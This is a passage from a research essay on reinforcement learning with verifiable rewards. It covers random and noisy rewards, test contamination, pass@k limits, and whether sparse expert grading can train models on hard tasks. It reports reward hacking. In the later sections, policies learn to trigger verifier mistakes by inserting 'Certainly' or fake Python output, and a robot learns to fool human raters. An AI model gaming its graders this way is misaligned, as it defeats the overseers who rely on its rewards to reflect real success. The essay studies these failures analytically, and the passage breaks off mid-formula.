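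Whether this helps depends on which habit becomes more common. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it could not run the code. When asked for the distance between two points, for example, it wrote a short program, wrote the program's supposed output to fifteen decimal places, and gave the correct answer, 3√13. Shao and colleagues call this code reasoning. The model was right in 60.9% of its answers with code and 28.0% of those without. (A table in the same paper gives 35.0% for answers without code, but only 28.0% is consistent with the overall score of 49.4%.) Under random reward, the share of answers with code gradually rose to 95.6%.

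If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same while the share of answers with code rose to 95.6%, the overall score would have reached about 59.5%. By this rough estimate, the habit explains ten of the 21.4 points gained with random reward, or roughly half.

Experiments that directly change how a model reasons support the view that code reasoning affects accuracy. When Shao and colleagues made Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin every answer with a sentence announcing that it would use Python, its score rose by 15.0 points without any training. The same sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, which wrote code in 92.2% of its answers but was more accurate without it, lost 19.4 points. In another test, they withheld the reward from any output containing Python. The format reward then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the incorrect reward helped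 as much as before on MATH-500, so code reasoning can't be the only habit involved. They mention repeating text less as another.

The evidence that clipping causes the growth is weaker. The average probability of the tokens in the policy's outputs rose during training with clipping and stayed level without it. Runs without clipping showed no reliable improvement over 650 steps, but when Shao and colleagues repeated them with different random seeds, the results varied enormously and some runs reached high scores. They also tried making only one update per batch, so that ρ never left 1. Those runs were steadier, but made an eighth as many updates and so had fewer chances to change. Shao and colleagues called the clipping mechanism a conjecture in 2025, but by February 2026 they were presenting it as the explanation, adding that the gains from random reward "do not reflect genuine capability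 improvements".

### Test questions that the model had already seen

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, attribute Qwen's gains from random reward to contamination: test questions had leaked into its pretraining data. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, too recent to be in Qwen's training data, Qwen completed none of the problems word for word and answered 2.0% correctly.

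On the same test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 20% of the AIME 2024 problems and none of the AIME 2025 problems when given 60% of the text. Contamination would therefore explain why spurious rewards worked on the 2024 exam and mostly failed on the 2025 exam.

Wu and colleagues accept the clipping derivation but conclude instead that clipping makes memorised solutions more likely, because their tokens are already very probable. They also point to a fault in how researchers measure the starting score. The base model had not been trained on the chat template, a fixed layout of markers around the question and answer, and it scored much lower with the template than without it. Training taught the model to handle the template, and much of the apparent gain only brought it back to its original score without the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by Shao and colleagues, reports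 a related effect, in which a prompt unrelated to mathematics raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% without any training.

Wu and colleagues built RandomCalculation, a program that generates arithmetic problems from random numbers and operations, to test random rewards on questions that no model could have memorised. They trained on 700 problems and tested on 300, once with five-step problems and once with ten-step ones. Correct rewards produced steady gains. Random rewards and rewards for common wrong answers made training unstable and produced at best small gains, which faded on the longer problems. Inverted rewards, which are given only for wrong answers and so have a J of −1, quickly destroyed the model's performance.

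RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in more than its freshness, however. Its answers often run to many decimal places, so the policy almost never gets one exactly right, and Wu and colleagues replaced the usual right-or-wrong reward with partial credit:

reward = 1 − 0.5 · min(|error|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|error| / |true answer|, 1)

If the true answer is 8,586 and the policy's answer is off by 100, the reward is still 0.49. Random rewards may have failed here because the questions were new or because the model rarely came close to solving them, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

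Memorised text and code reasoning may also partly overlap. Some of the solutions Qwen produced from truncated problems contained valid Python, which suggests that its training text included test problems with worked solutions in code. But Shao and colleagues found that the model kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in standard problems, which simple recall would not allow. When they retold a problem as a different story, the model stopped using code. It seems to have learned methods that go beyond recalling the text but are tied to familiar kinds of question.

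*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes the gains to specific layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall. However, its tests treat every question the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked. A habit such as code reasoning would also turn wrong answers into right ones, so this selection assumes part of the conclusion.

### Gains without clipping, and perhaps without contamination

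Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both explanations. They repeated the random-reward experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with nearly the same settings and found that clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. In their runs, training without clipping often raised the MATH-500 score, while training with it sometimes lowered the score. They also calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction that clipping makes.

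That calculation compares sizes, but direction matters too. Under random reward the unclipped part points one way and then another, so it averages zero and its total grows only with the square root of the number of updates. If the smaller correction always pointed the same way, its total would grow in proportion to the number of updates and catch up after about 17² ≈ 290. A run of 300 steps with eight updates each has 2,400. The unclipped runs that improved are better evidence against clipping as the explanation, and they are fairly close to Shao and colleagues' own unclipped runs, which also reached high scores at times.

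Entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability over different tokens, consistently fell throughout training with clipping and rose without it. Scores could improve in either case, so lower entropy doesn't by itself make a policy more accurate.

Chen, Li and colleagues attribute the gains under random reward to the strength of the starting policy. They used random reward to train R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that had learned from the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In a run without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then dropped sharply around step 150 when the updates grew out of control. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on harder questions from past AIME exams, its score fluctuated without improving, while the distilled Llama and the larger QwQ-32B made steady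 early gains.

Their mathematical model is less convincing than these experiments. It measures "damage", the advantage that correct outputs lose when the rewards are random. If c outputs in a group of G are correct, the expected damage is c(G − c)/G. In a group of 16, this is 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are, so a strong policy loses less. But it is also 1.75 when only two are correct. The expected damage equals all the advantage that accurate rewards would have given the correct outputs, so the strong policy loses less only because it had less to gain. The model can explain why training fluctuates less for strong policies, but not why their accuracy improves.

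The claim that contamination isn't needed also remains unproven. Chen, Li and colleagues write that the distilled Llama's base and teacher models both show contamination on MATH-500, the test on which it improved. Their experiments do show that contamination is not enough, because the smaller Qwen model is probably contaminated too and gained little. The basic finding that random reward can improve a model is also disputed. Chen, Li and colleagues report that Oertell and colleagues found no consistent gain and sometimes a loss, though with shorter outputs, different training questions, a learning rate one-fifth as large and half the batch size.

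The table sets the main findings against the three explanations.

| Finding | Clipping strengthens a habit | Training retrieves memorised solutions | Strong policies benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random reward helps Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 | Explained | Explained | Partly; the model starts near 50% |
| Random reward fails on ordinary Llama models | Explained; they have no useful code habit | Explained; they have memorised little | Explained |
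| Spurious gains mostly vanish on AIME 2025 | Partly | Explained | Explained |
| A forced opening about Python adds 15 points | Explained | Not explained | Not explained |
| Random reward gives no steady gain on RandomCalculation | Partly | Explained | Explained |
| The distilled Llama improves | Unknown; its habits were not measured | Explained only if it is contaminated | Explained |
| Some runs without clipping improve | Not explained | Not explained | Not explained, except as luck |

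The explanations can all be partly true, and under each, the improvement from random rewards comes from something the model had before training. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 7.7 points more from correct rewards than from random ones, so only about a quarter of its 29.1-point gain depended on the reward being informative. Studies of noisy rewards on this model should therefore measure gains against its score after training on random rewards.

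### Whether correct rewards add ability

Correct rewards might still work better than random ones only because they draw out existing ability in a more targeted way. Shao and colleagues found that, with correct rewards, the model used code reasoning more at first, then less as its plain-language reasoning became more accurate. They took this as a sign of real learning. Other researchers have tried to settle the question by comparing pass@k before and after training.

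Suppose a model solves one problem half the time and another 1% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 25.5%, and its average pass@256, the chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts, is 96%. Training then raises the first success rate to 95% and lowers the second to 0.05%. Pass@1 rises to 47.5% because the model solves the first problem more reliably, but pass@256 falls to 56% because it has almost lost the ability to solve the second. If training had added ability, the model would now solve some problems within 256 attempts that it couldn't before.

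Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found the first pattern. As training with correct rewards progressed, the range of problems that models could solve often narrowed, and the base models could already produce the reasoning in the trained models' outputs. They concluded that the base model sets the limit on what the trained model can solve. Six common RLVR algorithms performed similarly and stayed well short of that limit. Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, extended the range.

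Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, obtained a similar result with newer models. They trained five models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families and tested them on MATH-500 and two AIME exams. Ordinary RLVR lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points. They then sampled 256 outputs per problem to find problems at the edge of the model's reach, trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of those problems, and ran ordinary GRPO on suitably difficult problems. After three rounds of this, pass@256 was 9.8 points above the base models.

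Grading identifies which of the policy's own outputs was right, whereas a worked solution gives the policy an output it might never have written. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the worked solutions from that of the choice of problems, but it suggests that when a task is beyond the model's ability, an expert might help more by solving a few examples than by grading many failures.

Other experiments found that reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model's abilities. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), Liu and colleagues argue that ProRL, a method of prolonged training, can solve some problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) adds that the gains came on tasks where the base model did poorly, specifically puzzles about shapes made of letters. Its own experiment uses a family of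 synthetic puzzles, 742 for training and 100 for testing. Qwen3-4B fully solved none of them within 128 attempts each, but solved all of them after reinforcement learning in stages. Contamination or a better prompt is unlikely to explain the result, because the puzzles need strategies outside the model's usual training data.

Wu and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind. On RandomCalculation, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with correct rewards beat the best of 16 attempts by the original model, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not. They attribute Qwen's gain to its accuracy at single arithmetic steps, which training extended to longer chains.

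Their explanation suggests how both sides can be right. Suppose a problem has 20 steps and a policy gets each one right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so a pass@256 test would classify the problem as beyond its ability. If training on shorter problems raises its accuracy per step to 90%, it solves the 20-step problem about one time in eight. The policy could do each step from the start, but in practice it could not complete the whole solution. Reinforcement learning can apparently build new abilities from old ones when the policy can practise on easier versions of the task or earn partial credit. The policy has much less to learn from when the only reward is for complete success on the hard task.

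Pass@k is an imperfect measure of what a model knows. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Counting these lucky guesses overstates the base model's ability and understates how much new ability later training created. Cai, Fang and colleagues cite studies that judge the reasoning as well as the answer and reach more favourable conclusions about RLVR. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* cites work in which imitation rivalled reinforcement learning, with a model trained on its own correct answers and no policy gradient.

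### When drawing out ability is enough

A defender of sparse oversight can accept most of this and reply that expert oversight need not teach anything if the model already has the ability. A model that has read much of a field's literature may already write a sound research plan on some attempts, and the expert's job would be to make it do so every time. None of the researchers named here makes this whole argument, but Shao and colleagues come close to the first half when they conclude that even corrupted supervision can improve reasoning if it triggers useful existing behaviour.

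There is evidence that drawing out existing ability can take little supervision. The same study trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a single correctly labeled problem, using a method from Wang and colleagues, and its MATH-500 score rose by 26.0 points. The forced opening sentence needed no grading. The base models that Yue and colleagues tested could also solve considerably more problems than RLVR had brought out, which leaves room for better elicitation.

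Experts would still have to supply information, because random reward strengthens whatever habit is common, good or bad. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B shows what a few informative rewards might do. It used code in nearly all its answers on MATH-500, although its answers were right 39.9% of the time with code and 61.5% without it. When rewards steered it towards plain language, 93.9% of its gain came from answers that switched from code to words. Choosing between two habits that a model already has should take much less feedback than building a new one, so the reply is strongest where a model fails because it chooses the wrong approach.

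The reply also implies a ceiling. If training only redistributes probability among outputs that the model could already produce, then its success rate with one attempt can rise at most to the share of tasks that the original model would solve in many attempts:

pass@1 after training ≤ pass@k before training, for large k

Codex solved 28.8% of problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. Perfect elicitation from those hundred attempts would more than double its one-attempt score, but the other 29.8% of problems would remain unsolved, however many gradings there were and however accurate. Allowing more attempts per problem would raise this limit somewhat, and building up from easier tasks may raise it too, as the puzzle experiment suggests. Neither helps much if experts grade only complete attempts at a hard task and every attempt fails.

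Finding the ceiling also takes a lot of time in a field that needs expert judgement. In mathematics, a program can check 256 outputs in seconds. An expert who takes half an hour to grade each output would need 128 hours to learn whether the model can solve a single task within 256 attempts. That is about a quarter of the 500 hours needed to grade 1% of the outputs in a run of the size Ye and Benton used.

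## Whether the results hold on tasks the model rarely solves

Expert oversight would be most useful on tasks the policy solves only occasionally, because there are some successes to reinforce but not many. So the argument depends on noise tolerance holding at low success rates, and few of the flipped-reward experiments start that low. Lv and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B started at about 5% on MATH-500, but Shao and colleagues' figures imply that the same model scores about 42% on that test before training. The low start therefore probably came from the prompt or the answer format, and the model could already do much of the mathematics.

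### Weak supervision in three domains

Rahman and colleagues varied the subject as well as the quality of supervision. They used mathematics, science (physics, chemistry and biology) and two kinds of computer-generated graph puzzle (Quantum Lock and Largest Island). They chose these domains because pretraining text contains a lot of mathematics, a moderate amount of science and few such puzzles. They trained general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, Qwen2.5-Math models (pretrained on another trillion tokens of mathematical text) and instruction-tuned Llama models, all with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. Every run used GRPO with eight outputs per problem and lasted 496 updates.

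Their scarce-data experiments used between 8 and 2,048 problems. To compare runs, they recorded the update at which the average training reward first came within 1% of its maximum, and how much the model's test score had risen by then. The table shows runs on eight problems.

| Policy | Training problems | Updates until the reward levelled off | Gain by then, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Mathematics | 302 | 29.7 on MATH-500 |
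| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Mathematics | 55 | 10.8 on MATH-500 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Science | 268 | 14.5 on a set of hard science questions |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Science | 61 | 1.8 on the same questions |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Graph puzzles | 150 | 19.8 on Largest Island |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Graph puzzles | 29 | 1.8 on Largest Island |

For Qwen on mathematics and science, training on eight problems worked nearly as well as training on 2,048. The Llama models learned their eight problems quickly but gained less on new ones, and they needed at least 512 problems to improve meaningfully. On Quantum Lock, however, Llama gained more than Qwen (10.1 points versus 8.3).

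To test noisy reward, Rahman and colleagues replaced some of the reference answers in a set of 2,048 problems with the wrong answer the model gave most often in 96 attempts. The verifier then marks every correct output on those problems wrong and rewards a mistake the policy often makes. With up to 30% of the answers replaced, most combinations of model and domain ended close to their results with no answers replaced. Qwen kept its gains on mathematics and science with up to 70% replaced. Performance fell for Qwen on graph puzzles and for Llama on mathematics and science once half the answers were wrong. Llama's training reward in mathematics rose almost identically at every noise level, which suggests that it memorised wrong answers about as easily as right ones.

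They also tried two kinds of reward that need no reference answers. One rewarded an output if its answer matched the most common answer among 16 attempts, and the other rewarded the model's own confidence. Only the Qwen2.5-Math models benefited from majority voting, and rewarding confidence eventually ruined performance in every setting. Under majority voting, Qwen2.5-3B learned to answer "0" to science questions regardless of their content. In one output it correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer and earned full reward because the other attempts had done the same. Majority voting is unlikely to make up for a shortage of expert time on a task that the policy rarely solves, because the most common answer is usually wrong.

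Rahman and colleagues attribute the failures to unfaithful reasoning, meaning reasoning that does not support the final answer. They used a language model to judge whether each output's steps justified its conclusion. On mathematics, Llama's outputs were more varied than Qwen's, but many of its correct answers did not follow from the steps before them. The diagnosis depends on the judge, and pairs of judge models agreed well but not perfectly (Cohen's kappa was 0.65 and 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

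The researchers tested the diagnosis by preparing Llama-3.2-3B in different ways before reinforcement learning. They continued pretraining some versions on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned every version on 43,500 mathematics problems, using either full reasoning traces (step-by-step workings) or only the final solutions. They then ran reinforcement learning under each of three conditions: eight problems, 70% wrong reference answers, or majority voting.

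The version with both the extra pretraining and the reasoning traces gained most in all three conditions. Reasoning traces without the extra pretraining helped modestly with eight problems and with majority voting, but not meaningfully with 70% wrong answers. Fine-tuning on solutions alone mostly failed, and the standard instruction-tuned Llama stayed flat or got worse. A developer can therefore build noise tolerance into a model, at least in mathematics. But the preparation used 43,500 problems with checked answers and full workings, and a field short of expert graders is unlikely to have such data.

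### What the difficulty filter removes

Rahman and colleagues kept only problems that the policy solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts, so all of these results concern problems it could already solve some of the time. They then drew problems as evenly as possible from the 15 levels of difficulty, which gives an average starting success rate of about 50%, the rate at which learning is fastest according to Rad and colleagues' theory. The sets of eight problems were harder. By the procedure Rahman and colleagues describe, which takes one problem per level starting with the hardest, the policy had solved these eight between one and eight times out of 16, or 28% of the time on average.

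The filter is reasonable for a study of noise, since GRPO has nothing to compare on a problem with no successes. But it removes many problems that the policy can solve. A problem with a 5% success rate has a 44% chance of producing no success in 16 attempts. At a 1% success rate the chance is 85%, and at 0.1% it is 98%. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) makes a similar point about training with eight outputs per problem. The policy will almost certainly solve a problem with a 5% success rate at least once in 256 attempts, but it will often fail all of eight attempts, so the problems with no successes in eight attempts include both impossible and merely difficult ones.

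The hard science questions in the table were 50 held-out problems that Rahman and colleagues' smaller models had solved exactly once in 16 attempts. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 14.5 points on these after training on eight science problems from the filtered set. Training on moderately difficult problems can therefore improve performance on harder ones, but the experiment does not show how noisy rewards would affect training on the hard questions themselves.

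Problems from every domain had to pass the filter, so low starting success can't be the main reason Qwen tolerated wrong answers less well on graph puzzles than on mathematics. Unfamiliarity with the domain is a better explanation. Expert tasks may be both unfamiliar and rarely solved, and these experiments vary only familiarity.

### What a reward is worth when success is rare

Even if noise stays random, its effect grows as the success rate falls. Suppose a verifier makes each kind of mistake 20% of the time, so a = b = 0.2 and J = 0.6. The share of rewarded outputs that are actually correct is

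(1 − b)p / [(1 − b)p + a(1 − p)]

Suppose a verifier rewards 80% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones. If the model solves a task half the time, 80% of the rewards go to correct outputs. If it solves the task 1% of the time, 100 outputs contain on average one correct output, which receives 0.8 rewards on average, and 99 wrong ones, which together receive 19.8. Only about 4% of the rewards then go to correct outputs, although the verifier is as accurate as before. The same base-rate effect makes most positive results false when doctors screen for a rare disease.

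| Success rate p | Rewarded outputs that are correct | Gradings needed, relative to a perfect verifier at the same p | Groups of eight containing both a success and a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 2.8 times | 99% |
| 0.1 | 31% | 5.9 times | 57% |
| 0.01 | 4% | 46 times | 8% |

The third column compares the useful part of an update with its scatter. Each graded output contributes (r − μ) · g to the update, where r is its reward, μ = a + Jp is the average reward and g is the direction that makes the output more likely. On average this contribution equals

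J · p(1 − p) · (average g of correct outputs − average g of wrong outputs)

Its variance is roughly μ(1 − μ) times the average squared length of g. Averaging over n outputs divides the variance by n and leaves the useful part unchanged. The number of gradings needed for a given ratio of signal to scatter is therefore proportional to μ(1 − μ) / [J · p(1 − p)]². For a perfect verifier, μ = p and J = 1, and the expression reduces to 1 / [p(1 − p)]. Dividing one by the other gives

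relative gradings needed = μ(1 − μ) / [J² · p(1 − p)]

At p = 0.01, μ is 0.206, so the result is 0.1636 / (0.36 × 0.0099), or about 46.

The calculation assumes that the length of g does not depend on whether the output earned a reward. If the policy had only one possible wrong output, that output would already have a probability of 99%, and raising or lowering that probability would not change the policy much. Mistaken rewards would then do little harm, and the figure at p = 0.01 would be about 1.5 instead of 46. With ten equally likely wrong outputs, the figure would be about 39. A language model can be wrong in many ways on a hard task, so the larger figures are probably closer to the truth, but they are estimates of scatter, not measurements of a training run.

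False positives are again the more damaging kind of mistake. At p = 0.01, a verifier with J = 0.6 that rejects 40% of correct outputs and never rewards a wrong one needs 1.7 times as many gradings as a perfect verifier. A verifier with the same J that rewards 40% of wrong outputs and never rejects a correct one needs 68 times as many. At p = 0.5, both need 2.3 times as many gradings as a perfect verifier.

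Even a careful expert can have this problem. Suppose an expert wrongly approves 2% of incorrect outputs and wrongly rejects 2% of correct ones, so that J is 0.96. On a task with p = 0.01, only a third of the outputs the expert approves are correct, and the expert must grade about three times as many outputs as a perfect expert would. Premise 5 of the argument, that experts have a J close to 1, is therefore not enough for rarely solved tasks. The experts' false-positive rate must also be small compared with p.

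By the same formula, even a perfect verifier needs about 25 times as many gradings at p = 0.01 as at p = 0.5, because most gradings only show that another attempt failed.

### Groups with nothing to compare

Under an accurate verifier, a GRPO group teaches the policy something only if it contains both a success and a failure. With eight outputs, the chance of this is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

In the table, it falls from 99% at p = 0.5 to 8% at p = 0.01. It is around 40% on the hardest problems that Rahman and colleagues kept, which the model solves about once in 16 attempts.

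A noisy verifier hides the problem from a developer who tracks only how often training produces an update, because its mistakes also produce updates from groups with no correct output. With a = b = 0.2 and p = 0.01, these mistakes raise the share of groups that produce an update from 8% to 84%, but about nine in ten of those groups contain no correct output.

Changing the baseline doesn't help. Rahman and colleagues replaced the group's mean reward with a constant of 0, so that only rewarded outputs affected the update, or 1, so that only unrewarded ones did. On science problems, both versions raised the one-attempt success rate about as much as ordinary GRPO. With a baseline of 1, a group of eight failures does produce an update, because the algorithm pushes down every output. But if the policy never succeeds, these pushes cancel on average, for the same reason that updates from identical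 rewards do, leaving only random noise.

Low success rates also rise slowly. Rad and colleagues solve their equation exactly for a perfect verifier. Their solution implies that a policy starting at a 1% success rate needs 3.7 times as many updates to reach 50% as one starting at 10%, and a policy starting at 0.1% needs about 12 times as many. These figures describe the average path and leave out random variation from sampling. At a 0.1% success rate, a policy that writes eight outputs per problem will often go a hundred groups of eight outputs without a success.

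### Training that starts from no successes

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) studies the extreme case, in which the model never succeeds at the task before training. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct a list of connections in a star-shaped graph and asked it for the path from the centre to a named endpoint. In the hard version, ten branches of ten nodes leave the centre, and the untrained model never found the path. Its success rate was still zero after each of four training methods, three of which are meant to make better use of scarce rewards.

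The reason is clearest for VinePPO, which assigns credit to individual steps. After each step of a solution, it samples several ways of finishing and estimates how much the step changed the chance of success. If every attempt fails from every point, the change is always zero, so the step rewards are zero, as is the final reward. Rewarding Progress estimates the same change with a different model, called a prover. Prakash and Buvanesh supplied provers that solved about 65% and 85% of the hard puzzles. These gave non-zero step rewards about 50% and 60% of the time, respectively, but the policy still failed and often ended up repeating characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers reasoned too differently from the policy for their rewards to be useful.

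All four methods worked on a smaller puzzle, with three branches of three nodes, which the model solved about 20% of the time at the start. The obstacle was therefore the lack of successes, not the methods. Making half the training puzzles easier, with five branches of five nodes, worked on the hard puzzle without any change to the algorithm.

Other easy puzzles did not help. When the puzzles in the easier half had two branches of five nodes, the model learned to explore two branches and commit to an answer, which fails when there are ten branches. When they had five branches of two nodes, the model learned to look up the answer directly. In both cases it solved only the easier half. A mixture of all four sizes worked, so developers didn't need to know in advance which easy puzzles would teach the right skill.

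*RL Grokking Recipe* uses puzzles that Qwen3-4B never solved in 128 attempts. Ordinary GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress on them. Rewarding each program for the share of software tests it passed gave early progress, but this stopped after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of outputs fully correct. Training then switched back to the pass-or-fail reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

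This is the best evidence that reinforcement learning can take a model from almost no success to reliable success, but the run required a great deal of checking. Each step used 48 problems with 16 outputs each, so the 450-step plateau alone produced about 345,000 outputs. These were easy to check with a program, but experts spending half an hour on each would need more than 170,000 hours. Anyone who judged the run by its success rate during the plateau would probably have stopped it.

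*Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) trains a model on its own written reviews of its failed attempts instead of on rewards. Some of its experiments each use a single software-repair task that Qwen3.5-4B had failed in all 64 initial attempts. After 40 updates, the success rate during training reached 1.75% on a task from SymPy, a Python mathematics library, and 3.29% on one from the SymbiFlow project.

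Those rates are too low to show that training improved the model's success rate. If the rate had already been 1.75% before training, the model would still have failed all 64 attempts about 32% of the time, or about 12% of the time at a rate of 3.29%. A larger sample from the original model would settle the question. Still, a method that can produce rare successes without expert help would be useful, because it would give the experts something to reward.

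### Raising the success rate before the experts grade

These results suggest that sparse expert oversight could still work on hard tasks if developers first raise the policy's success rate by cheaper means, such as training it on easier problems that a program can check, fine-tuning it on worked solutions or starting with a stronger model. Experts would then grade a policy that succeeds often enough to learn from their grades, rather than one that fails 99 times in 100.

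By the calculation above, raising p from 0.01 to 0.1 would cut the number of gradings about ninefold with a perfect verifier and about 70-fold with a verifier that errs 20% of the time in each direction. Training on easier tasks can prepare a model for harder ones. One of Prakash and Buvanesh's provers trained only on puzzles with five branches of five nodes, yet it solved about 65% of puzzles with ten branches of ten nodes. Rahman and colleagues' repair of Llama through fine-tuning supports the same reply, as does the curriculum that Cai, Fang and colleagues built around a teacher's worked solutions.

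Training on easier versions of a task works best where someone can adjust the difficulty. In star-graph tasks, researchers can set the number and length of branches, and a program can generate thousands of graphs of each size. It is less clear what an easier version of designing a good experiment would be. Homework problems in experimental design may have checkable answers because they leave out what makes the real task hard, just as a two-branch graph leaves out the need to search widely. Mixing many levels of difficulty protects against choosing a bad one only if at least one level teaches the skill that the hard task requires.

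A stronger starting model would avoid this difficulty, since p depends on the model as much as on the task. When *RL Grokking Recipe* appeared in September 2025, only GPT-5 had more than negligible success on the medium-difficulty versions of its puzzles, and no model tested could solve the hard ones. But as models improve and p rises on today's tasks, developers will want experts to grade harder tasks, where p is still low. If developers only want the model to become more reliable at what it can already do, the experts' grades would mostly serve elicitation.

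### A narrow range of models and tasks

How far these results extend is uncertain because most of the experiments used similar models. Qwen models produced most of the positive results, and several of the failures come from the few Llama models trained alongside them. Rahman and colleagues treat the two families as stand-ins for strong and weak preparation in a domain. Their repair of Llama supports this reading for mathematics, but they did not repeat it for science or graph puzzles, and they list the limited range of model families and sizes as a weakness.

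The experiments also covered a limited range of model sizes. Prakash and Buvanesh used a single model with 1.5 billion parameters. They expect larger models to fail in the same way once the task is hard enough, but did not test this. The largest policy in the random-reward experiments was QwQ-32B, with 32 billion parameters, and the flipped-reward experiments used smaller models.

The tasks are also unlike expert work. Most are mathematics problems with a single short answer, and the rest are mainly short programs, science questions and generated puzzles. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of verifier error, but limited their search to rewards that a program or a model computes automatically. Automatic checking lets researchers train for hundreds of steps and know how often the policy really succeeds, which they need to study noise, but it also means the evidence comes mainly from tasks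 that don't need experts.

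## Whether expert mistakes behave like random noise

In most of the flipping experiments, the reward errors are random, as premise 1 of the argument requires. Experts make some random errors too, but they also misjudge work on hard tasks in systematic ways. A reviewer who trusts confident prose, or distrusts any method outside their own training, will do so again on the next output. A policy trained on such verdicts may learn to write confident prose.

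Writers on AI risk disagree about how much bias in human ratings matters. Optimists note that a neural network can learn to read handwritten digits from data with twenty random labels for every correct one. Twenty random labels spread over ten digits give each digit about two, and the correct label gives the true digit a third. They argue that if networks can learn despite that much noise, biased human ratings should hurt their performance only slightly.

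The pessimists reply that the digit result depends on how the wrong labels are spread. If every labeller reads a certain style of 7 as a 1, then 1 is the most common label for that style, and the network learns to answer 1. Better learning makes it reproduce the mistake more closely. Human raters make systematic mistakes like this, and a policy trained on their ratings moves towards whatever they overrate. In an early experiment, people judged a simulated robot's movements, and the robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and a ball so that it appeared to be grasping the ball.

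The optimists answer that the robot learned from ratings alone. A language model learns most of its abilities from text before anyone rates it, and a KL penalty can limit how much later training changes it. The pessimists think pretraining makes raters easier to exploit, because human writing contains much information about what persuades people. The dispute is partly about whether the model discovers a grader's systematic mistakes during training, which experiments can test if the researchers know what those mistakes are.

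### Mistakes that the policy can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built mistakes of their choosing into a program that checks arithmetic. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B with a variant of GRPO to add and subtract lists of three to six decimal numbers. Each run had 500 steps of 256 outputs. The table shows the share of attempts that were correct on 500 new questions.

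| Verifier's mistake | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rewards a random half of wrong outputs | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Refuses a random half of correct outputs | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Refuses correct outputs that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rewards answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Rewards any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
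| Rewards any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random mistakes mostly delayed learning, as Rad and colleagues' theory predicts, although OLMo still ended 13.5 points short when the verifier rejected half of its correct outputs. Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm because the policy could avoid them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every output in English, so b began close to 1, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

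Systematic false positives did much more damage. When the verifier accepted near misses, almost every output earned a reward by about step 50, which left GRPO with no differences in reward to learn from, and learning stalled. Rewarding "Certainly" also led to a plateau, with outputs that opened with the word and then did mostly sound arithmetic. Rewarding "python" made the policy write imitation code followed by an arbitrary number as the code's result. In that run, the share of questions Qwen could solve within sixteen attempts fell from 86.2% before training to 4.0% afterwards. The same three patterns appeared with three random seeds and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

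A high J at the start of training does not rule out such a collapse. Suppose a tenth of the policy's outputs contain a trigger word and only 5% of these are correct, while 20% of the other outputs are correct. A verifier that rewards every output with the word, and otherwise judges perfectly, wrongly rewards about 12% of wrong outputs. Its J is 0.88, close to that of the rule-based checker on MATH-500. But an output with the word always gets a reward of 1, and an output without it gets 0.2 on average. Training therefore makes the word more common until every output contains it. By then a is 1 and J is 0, and the success rate has fallen from 18.5% to about 5%.

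### Predicting the damage

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference between a plateau and a collapse with a quantity they call conditional advantage. For a trigger t, it is

C(t) = average of A*(y) over the outputs y that contain t

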